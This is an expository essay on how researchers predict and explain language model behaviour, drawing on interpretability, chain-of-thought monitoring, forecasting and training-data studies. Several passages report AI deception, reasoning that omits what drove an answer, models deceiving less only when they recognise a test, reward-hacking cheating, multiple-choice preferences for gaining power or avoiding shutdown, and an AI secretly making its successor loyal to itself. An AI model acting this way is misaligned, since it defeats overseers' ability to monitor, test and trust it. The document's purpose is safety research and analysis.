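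### The features behind a truth probe

A direction in a language model usually mixes many things. To separate them, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or tone.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that features which respond to a word in the input seldom make the model produce that word. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 model responded reliably to the word "primary", but strengthening it a little had no effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school". Another feature did not respond to "hair" but made the model write sensible sentences about hair. Features that respond to the input were common in early layers, and features that affect the output were common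 in late ones. When Arad and colleagues chose features by their effect on the output, steering the model with them worked two to three times better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts that are present inside a model but not aligned with the directions that affect its output, so steering along them has no effect.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the features behind a truth probe. They told a Gemma 2 model to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. They then ranked 16,384 features, once by how closely each feature aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in that feature. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists.

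Removing features that ranked highly in both ways changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18 per cent, so the direction did affect the answers, but mostly not through the features that lined up with it best.

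These figures probably overstate the contrast. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12 per cent of answers and the probe's own features 8.5 per cent. They also studied only one layer of one model. Nearly all the changed answers went from "true" to "false", and the model's accuracy fell, so the changes did not make it honest.

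### When prediction and control agree

Some internal states both predict a model's behaviour and change it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions twice, and allowed it to decline to answer only in the second round. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, adjusted to match how often such answers were right. Confidence in the first round predicted which questions the model would decline in the second. For each 0.1 increase in confidence, the probability of declining was about 12 percentage points lower.

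GPT-4o's internal activity is not public, so the researchers used Google's Gemma 3 to test whether confidence was a cause of declining to answer. They measured the difference between the model's activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then pushed its activity in either direction along that difference. The model declined 66.5 per cent of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7 per cent under the strongest push towards high confidence.

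The push certainly affected whether the model declined, but perhaps not only through confidence. The researchers had sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to declining, so their direction could have included a tendency to decline as well as a lack of confidence. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from shifts in confidence, but the measure they used also included the probability of declining.

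The clearest agreement comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

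The researchers worked at OpenAI and so had access to the model's internal activity. They compared 2.1 million features before and after this training, then steered the model with each of 1,000 of the features whose activity had risen most. The "toxic persona" feature, as they called it, had the strongest effect. It usually responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed such answers.

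This is good evidence that the toxic persona feature helps to cause the behaviour, because the interventions worked in both directions and in several models. It is not evidence that predictive features are usually causes, because the researchers selected this feature partly for its effect on behaviour. They started with features that had become more active in misaligned models, then kept the ten that steered best.

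### Does the chain of thought produce the answer?

Many current language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like the model's explanation of its answer. Researchers call it faithful if its steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually carries out (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). A chain of thought could be unfaithful because it leaves out something that influenced the answer, or because it had no influence on the answer.

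Experiments with hints can reveal when a model's chain of thought omits a cause of its answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask the question again but add that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model now answers C. If adding the hint reliably produces this change, the hint is a cause of the answer, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

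Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a study in 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. These percentages may not apply to newer models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the result with experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were shown not to be the causes.

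But a chain of thought that omits the hint may still be a cause of the answer. The hint might lead the model to write a plausible argument for C, and that argument might then lead it to answer C. Researchers could test this by copying the argument into a run without the hint and seeing whether the model still answers C.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut short the written reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the text influences the answer. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut off halfway, the model did not need the rest. An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The model may also be able to reach the same answer without the text, just as a man who walks both for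 the light and on his doctor's advice might still go out if she withdrew that advice.

A third method is to let the model continue from different points in its own reasoning. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied four reasoning models and six kinds of behaviour, including refusing a request and flattering the user. They collected ten responses to each prompt, and the behaviour varied between responses for 23 to 88 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour. They then cut each response after every sentence and let the model finish it ten times from each cut. If a behaviour becomes much more likely after a certain sentence, that sentence probably influences it.

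In one example, the model complied with a request 70 per cent of the time after beginning "Okay, so I need to" and 40 per cent of the time after beginning "Alright, so I need to". Kortukov and colleagues take this as a sign that small differences in wording matter. But each opening had only ten continuations, of which seven and four complied, and chance could easily produce such a gap.

They also say that if all ten responses to a prompt show the same behaviour, the model has effectively decided before it starts to reason. This doesn't follow, because the model's reasoning could produce the same behaviour every time, just as a walker could decide afresh every afternoon and always make the same choice. To find out whether the reasoning produces the behaviour, researchers would have to change the reasoning, not just repeat it.

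Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes to predict, from the model's activity partway through its reasoning, whether a behaviour would become more likely than not. These probes were right 64 to 91 per cent of the time. Probes trained only on finished answers, where the behaviour had already occurred, were worse at predicting it in advance. The researchers then used the predictive probes to control the models without editing their internal activity. At each step, they had the model write several possible next sentences and kept the one that the probe rated most likely to lead to the desired behaviour. The probe only has to predict which sentences will lead to the behaviour, so this can work even if the activity it reads is not a cause of that behaviour, just as someone can use a barometer to choose a dry day for a picnic.

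### Using the text to monitor a model

People who supervise AI systems often want to know from a model's chain of thought whether it is about to do something harmful. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well someone can infer the model's behaviour from this text, so it is a kind of predictability. *Lie to Me* distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, and describes work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because their reasoning omitted key factors.

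METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, replied to the hint studies in 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It pointed out that a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, much as a person can add two small numbers without paper. When its researchers made the hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, the chain of thought nearly always showed that the models had used the hints. This suggests that monitoring works best for behaviour that takes a lot of reasoning, but it offers less reassurance about harmful behaviour that takes little.

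Monitorability can also change between models. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. This does not show that the text influences the model's behaviour less, because a text can influence an answer without revealing what the answer will be.

### Can a model predict itself?

Another way to find out about a model is to ask it. *Looking Inward* (2024) tests whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. The researchers trained two models on facts about the first model's behaviour, then asked both to predict how the first would respond to a prompt, such as what the second character of its output would be. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. Its predictions also remained accurate after the researchers changed its behaviour with further training, so it was not just repeating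 facts it had learned earlier.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the second model might do worse simply because it is a different model, with different training data. In a separate test, its researchers asked models without special training about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

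Even if a model predicts its own behaviour better than any outsider can, it may lack information about what causes that behaviour. A model can predict the second character of its answer by working out the answer and reading off that character. Similarly, a person can predict what he would order in a restaurant by imagining the menu and choosing, without knowing why he prefers the soup.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that bears more directly on why a model does what it does. In each scenario, two decision rules applied equally well, and models had to predict which one they would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance. The paper interprets the self-prediction studies as evidence that models have special access to what they have learned, but not that they are explicitly aware of how they process information.

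Concept injection can test for such awareness. Researchers add the activity that represents a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices anything unusual. Because they put the concept there, they know what a correct report would be. If the model names the concept when it has been injected and not otherwise, the report depends on the internal state. This makes it better evidence than a confident explanation of an ordinary answer, where nobody has an independent record of the cause. In Anthropic's experiments with this method, models sometimes named the concept correctly but failed more often than not.

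### What "it is sycophantic" explains

People often say that a model praised a bad poem or agreed with a mistaken user because it is sycophantic. If "sycophantic" only means that the model often agrees with people when it shouldn't, the word describes how the model usually behaves without identifying a cause. The same is true of saying that a man went for a walk because it is his habit.

In one test, Kortukov and colleagues used posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had agreed that the person asking was at fault, so the researchers counted a model's answer as sycophantic if it said the person was not. If a model gives such answers to 80 posts out of 100, we can predict a probability of about 0.8 that it will side with the next such person. But the reason may be that it sides with whoever is asking, or that it tends not to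 blame anyone.

Someone could separate these explanations by rewriting each post so that the other person in the dispute is asking, while keeping the facts the same. A model that favours whoever asks will now blame the original poster. A model that tends not to blame anyone will still answer that the original poster did nothing wrong. Both models would score the same on the original test, and calling both sycophantic would hide this difference.

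A trait can explain more if it refers to a state inside the model. The toxic persona feature is a plausible candidate for such a state, much like the physical state that Armstrong identified with brittleness. Wang and colleagues found that this feature was already more active when only 5 per cent of a model's training examples were bad, although the model still showed no misaligned behaviour in their tests. Someone who saw only the model's behaviour could not have noticed the change.

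Researchers could test whether sycophancy is a trait of this kind by weakening a single feature and checking whether the model less often flatters poets, accepts wrong arithmetic and sides with people in disputes. If all three behaviours become rarer, "sycophancy" probably refers to a shared cause. If each responds to a different feature, the word is only a convenient label for several tendencies.

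Wang and colleagues' results suggest that "misaligned" is partly a label of this second sort. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Each model trained on bad examples had its own mixture of faults, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single feature.

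## When does forecasting an AI system require knowing the causes of its behaviour?

A model that sides with most people who ask about their forum disputes will probably side with the next one too, whether because it favours whoever asks or because it avoids blaming anyone. The reason matters to the forecast when the other party to each dispute asks instead.

This suggests that past behaviour is enough to forecast a system while conditions stay the same, but that the forecaster needs to know what causes the behaviour when the system is used in conditions different from those in which it was observed. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic, in which a model that had received standard safety training behaved well in chat-like conversations but went on misbehaving in tasks where it acted as an agent.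 A forecaster who had seen only the conversations would have wrongly predicted good behaviour in the tasks.

However, conditions never stay exactly the same. When the neighbours predict the walker's routine, they can ignore a new postman but perhaps not a stopped clock in the walker's hall. To know which changes matter, they need either some idea of what causes the walk or a record of what happened when similar things changed before. So even a forecast based only on past behaviour relies on the causal assumption that nothing with much influence on the behaviour has changed.

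### What behaviour reveals about choices in new conditions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an outsider can infer about an agent's choices after conditions shift. They formalise Dennett's intentional stance by assuming that the agent chooses as if it consulted a causal model, a set of rules for how each variable depends on others. It picks the option with the highest expected utility (a numerical measure of success) under this model. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision under the training conditions. The outsider sees the decisions and their results, but not the model.

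In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure, which is at either level 0 or level 1, also affects recovery. During training there are five equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
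| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

B cures 60 per cent of patients and A cures 40 per cent, so an agent that chooses for patients in general will choose B. Now suppose that everyone also takes a second drug, which holds blood pressure at level 1. Patients of kinds 1 and 4 were at level 1 already, so nothing changes for them. But the training data contain no information about how the other three kinds would do at level 1. Bellot and colleagues give two models that agree about everything in training and disagree about the new conditions:

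| Conditions | Cured by A | Cured by B |
|---|---|---|
| Training, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone at level 1, on one model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone at level 1, on the other model | 80% | 40% |

The agent will choose B if it has one of these models and A if it has the other. We could not tell which model it has from any record of its behaviour in training, but we might be able to tell from evidence inside the network.

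The outsider can still work out some limits. At level 1, B must cure at least the 40 per cent of patients who recovered on it at that level in training. A can cure at most 80 per cent: the 20 per cent who recovered on it at level 1 plus the 60 per cent whom nobody has observed there. So B's advantage over A in the agent's model is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. By the same reasoning, A's advantage over B is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The outsider can rule out an option only if some other option's minimum advantage over it is above zero. Here both minimums are negative, so the agent might choose either treatment.

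The answer depends on how common the new conditions were in training. Suppose that a proportion s of the training patients had been at level 1, and that at this level B still cured all of them and A cured half. B's smallest possible advantage is then

s − (0.5s + 1 − s) = 1.5s − 1

This is positive if s is more than two thirds. If 80 per cent of patients had been at level 1, for example, B would cure at least 80 per cent in the new conditions and A at most 60 per cent. The outsider could then be sure that the agent would not choose A, without knowing which model it had. So a forecaster can sometimes predict an agent without causal knowledge of it, even when conditions change, as long as the new conditions were already common in the old ones. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing the agent in several environments narrows the limits.

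Vague information about a shift is much less helpful. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, its past behaviour cannot rule out any option. Knowing that 90 per cent of the new patients are at level 1, compared with 40 per cent in training, helps a little. It raises B's smallest advantage for patients at that level from −1 to −0.55, but both options remain possible.

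These limits rest on strong assumptions and widen as those assumptions are weakened. If the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the smallest advantages drop from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The agent may also have acquired a goal that merely correlates with the one its developers measure. If the agent's own measure of health classifies recovered patients as healthy at least 90 per cent of the time, the smallest advantages are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two goals are related, both are −1, and past behaviour provides no information about what the agent will choose.

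But the limits allow for every model that fits the data, even far-fetched ones. A pharmacologist who knew that blood pressure makes little difference to how treatment B works could exclude many of these models. Bellot and colleagues show that causal assumptions like this tighten the limits, as we would expect from the rule.

We can learn even less from an agent's behaviour about whether it is trying to be fair. Suppose we call an agent's intentions fair if, according to its model, a patient would have done equally well had he belonged to a different ethnic group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with a model in which the patient would have done exactly as well, and also with one in which the outcome would have been very different. We therefore cannot establish from the agent's decisions alone that it intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to being fair.

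### Agents that cope with many changes

An agent that does well after many different changes to its environment must have learned something about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a precise version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They measure performance by regret, which is how much lower an agent's expected utility is than that of an agent that always chooses best. If regret stays low across a large enough set of changes, someone could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. The model is more accurate when regret is lower, and exact when the agent always chooses best.

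The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine that an agent chooses treatment B when we fix everyone's blood pressure at level 1, and treatment A when we fix it at level 0. We then tell it that we will fix the pressure at level 1 with probability q, and gradually raise q from 0 to 1. If it switches from A to B at q = 0.25, the two treatments must be equally good at that point:

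0.25 × (B's advantage at level 1) = 0.75 × (A's advantage at level 0)

B's advantage at level 1 is therefore three times A's advantage at level 0. With enough such switching points, for enough variables, we can work out which variables affect which others and how strongly.

The theorem assumes that the agent copes with separate changes to every variable in the environment and with random mixtures of such changes. The agent can know which change has occurred, so it only has to respond well. The theorem also assumes that the best choice depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well by always choosing the same thing. It leaves out a few finely balanced environments, in which some variable has effects that never alter the best choice.

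A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment it is deciding about. Classifying an image meets this condition, but driving a car does not. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to cases like driving. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", that is, when decisions affect the environment.

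Richens and Everitt use the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could match her across many such wards would need an equally accurate causal model. The theorem implies only that the agent's choices under all the shifts together contain the same information as this model. It doesn't imply that the model would be a separate part of the network that researchers could find with a probe.

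This is of little direct help to a forecaster who wants to know what the agent will do after a shift, because reconstructing the model requires a record of the agent's choices after a great many shifts. But if we have good reason to think that an agent copes with any change, we can work out which treatment is best in the new ward and predict that the agent will choose it, much as Yudkowsky could predict, without knowing the route, that his friend would reach the airport. This method requires causal knowledge of the ward instead of the agent, as well as confidence that the agent is pursuing the goal we think it is.

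### Estimating rare behaviour from a small sample

While conditions do stay the same, forecasters can do surprisingly well without any causal account. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but people may send it billions a day once it is in use. If each of a million queries has only a one-in-a-million chance of producing some harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is

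1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

A test with 1,000 of these queries would almost certainly miss the problem.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid this difficulty by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. Some queries are much riskier than others, so the riskiest query in a sample is usually riskier when the sample is larger. They found that if p is the probability that the riskiest of n sampled queries produces the behaviour, then −log(−log p) increases by about the same amount each time n is multiplied by the same factor.

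Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and under the rule it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10^−2.25, or 0.6 per cent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10^−1.69, or 2 per cent.

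Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest queries in each small sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the maximum among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the riskiest ones, underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for theirs.

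Researchers wrote system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and forecast the probability that the riskiest prompt would make the model choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, so it might behave differently when it could actually take such actions.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecasts are impressive given that they use no information about why some queries are riskier than others. According to statistical theory, they work because the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of a few standard patterns, whatever process generated them.

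Jones and colleagues' theory assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, and they don't study what happens when this is false. The walker's neighbours need a similar assumption to use the rule of succession, because new occasions have to be like the old ones. People who want harmful information may change the distribution by revising their queries when their first attempts fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a newer way to estimate the risk of each query, but its forecasts for unseen queries also assume that the distribution stays the same. To judge whether future queries will be like the test queries, a developer has to think about what makes people send them.

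### Predicting success from the demands of a task

A forecaster may also want to know whether a model will succeed at a task it has never been given. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science a question demands. Most ratings run from 0 to 5 or more, and a language model assigned them by following written rules. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. We can predict that the model will fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

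For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a statistical program to predict success from the ratings and a measure of how easily someone could guess the answer. They compared the results with those of two programs that used only the wording of the question. The table shows how often each program gave a question that the model had answered correctly a higher chance of success than one that it had not. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

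| What the program used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 83.9% | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| Full text, read by a retrained language model | 84.0% | 78.8% | 69.2% |
| Average of the words' meanings | 80.5% | 74.0% | 48.0% |

The rated demands were no better than the full text on familiar tasks, but they were better when the tasks changed. A likely reason is that a question's wording often reveals which benchmark it comes from, and so how hard it probably is, but this clue is useless or misleading for an unfamiliar benchmark. The demands seem closer to what makes a question hard.

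Zhou and colleagues say that their method provides causal explanations. That is plausible, but their evidence consists of correlations between ratings and success. One could test the claim by rewriting a question to require less specialist knowledge but just as much reasoning, then checking whether the model succeeds more often.

Even predictions based on the rated demands were less accurate on new benchmarks, mostly for reasoning models. The score for predicting OpenAI's o1 fell from 85 to 71 per cent, while the score for GPT-4o fell only from 88 to 83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in their training questions, which did not cover every combination of demands and included few that were hard enough for the best models to fail. The medical AI's patients posed the same difficulty, because nobody had observed what happens in part of the range. This method also requires testing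 each new model on the whole set of questions before predicting its results, and the 15 models in the study were all from 2025 or earlier.

### A test is a change of conditions

Developers test a model to forecast how it will behave when people use it, but the test itself may alter the behaviour. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes how the model behaves, the test is one of the causes of the behaviour observed.

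In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tried to train models not to pursue unintended goals covertly. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that deceptive behaviour in models such as OpenAI's o3 fell from around 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that recognising this caused them to deceive less. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

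An invented example shows how large that part could be. Suppose a model deceives in 20 per cent of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 35 per cent of tests, the measured rate of deception is 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13. If further training only raises recognition to 98 per cent, the measured rate falls to 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004. This matches the real drop from 13 to 0.4 per cent, yet the model would still deceive people 20 per cent of the time outside tests. The real training probably did more than raise recognition, but the two percentages alone don't show that it did.

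More recent experiments have looked inside models for signs that they recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the Olmo models, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. Information about whether the model was in a test was already present before assistant training. It became stronger while the model learned from example answers, then stayed level, but steering had a larger effect on behaviour at each later stage. Measuring only how strongly the information was present would have missed the growing effect of steering.

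Some models that appear to recognise a test may only be reacting to its layout. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that models could often distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. When the researchers gave each kind of text the other's format, the best score fell to 0.62, where guessing would score 0.5. On another set of questions, a neutral rewording disrupted 13 of the 36 models.

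In the same study, steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at three layers at once changed its results on three tasks. On one of them, the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests changed by 7.5 percentage points. Random steering had no such effect, but neither did gentle steering at a single layer in other models.

Developers need to know why a model behaves differently in tests because the remedies differ. If the model reacts to the format of a test, they can make their tests look like ordinary use. If it can infer from the situation that a request is artificial, a new format may not help. In that case, they could steer the model away from recognising tests and measure its behaviour again, though the steering may have other effects. They could also observe the model in real use, which avoids the problem but may reveal harmful behaviour only after it has done damage.

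### Extending a trend

Forecasters also extrapolate the progress of AI systems in general. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. It also estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. If one of these trends continues, the horizon a year after Claude Opus 4.5 will be either

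320 × 2^(365/89) ≈ 5,490 minutes, or about 92 hours

or

320 × 2^(365/196) ≈ 1,160 minutes, or about 19 hours

In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had raised the values for recent models by up to about a fifth. The correction lowers both forecasts, but by much less than the gap between them.

These formulas predict the horizon from the date alone, but the date does not cause the horizon. If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, the date would keep advancing and the horizon would stay where it was. The date predicts the horizon because the actual causes, including computing power, spending and training methods, have changed steadily over time. To choose between forecasts of 19 and 92 hours, a forecaster has to judge which of those changes will continue.

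Suppose progress sped up after 2024 because developers found a new training method and quickly increased the computing power they used for it. The faster trend should then last until they can no longer afford such large increases. If progress instead sped up because AI systems had begun to do useful research on their successors, better systems would produce further improvements, and even 92 hours might be too low. Both explanations fit the same past data, just as both causal models fitted the medical AI's training data.

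It may also be hard to tell afterwards which forecast was right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Both forecasts are above that limit, so METR would need longer tasks to distinguish them, and the new tasks might not measure quite the same thing.

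### Forecasts that become causes

The forecasts discussed so far have no effect on what they predict. But when people act on a forecast, it can change the outcome. It can make itself wrong, as with the lamp that does the opposite of whatever prediction someone enters on its keypad, or it can make itself more accurate. "Performative Prediction", a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, introduced that term for forecasts that influence their own targets.

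Imagine that 10 per cent of a bank's borrowers would default if the bank charged everyone its lowest rate. The bank charges more interest when it forecasts a higher default rate, p, and the extra cost pushes some borrowers into default, so the actual rate is 0.1 + 0.4p. A forecast of 0.1 produces a rate of 0.14. If the bank updates its forecast to 0.14, the rate becomes 0.156, and after a few more updates both settle where

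p = 0.1 + 0.4p

which gives p ≈ 0.167. The forecast is now correct, but two fifths of the defaults happen because of it. The bank could not discover this from the accuracy of its forecasts. It would have to ignore them for some borrowers, chosen at random, and compare the results.

Forecasts about AI systems may influence those systems by entering their training data, which include stories about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. A model that learns from this text might come to behave as the text describes. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' intentions.

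Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared models trained from scratch on texts that differed only in what they contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable weights. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

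The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. They based one question on a passage from *AI 2027*, a published forecast in which an AI system secretly makes its successor loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but had no counterparts for the rest. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices:

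| Training text | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers chose the text themselves, so this was an intervention on the training data and not just a correlation between training text and behaviour. The evidence is strongest for the documents about good behaviour, which had almost as much effect on questions they did not cover as on those they did. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, and only on questions they covered.

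Removing the discussion of AI made a bigger difference, but the filter was crude. It discarded about 9 per cent of the original text, so the loss of other material may also have affected the model's answers. The margins of error also cover only how much the results vary with the wording of the questions, not how much they would vary if someone trained the same kind of model again.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about bad behaviour now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to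 remove in later training. If so, pessimistic writing about AI could have opposite effects at different stages of training, and forecasting its effect on a finished assistant would require knowing how the stages interact.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* describes Anthropic research suggesting that what a model learns about the meaning of an action can also matter. Some models learn to cheat in training by exploiting flaws in how their developers score them, and this can lead to wider misbehaviour, called emergent misalignment. When the researchers added documents that broke the association between this cheating and being bad in general, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A forecaster who had learned from earlier models that cheating predicts other misconduct would have been wrong about the model given these documents, because they had removed the association that made cheating predictive.
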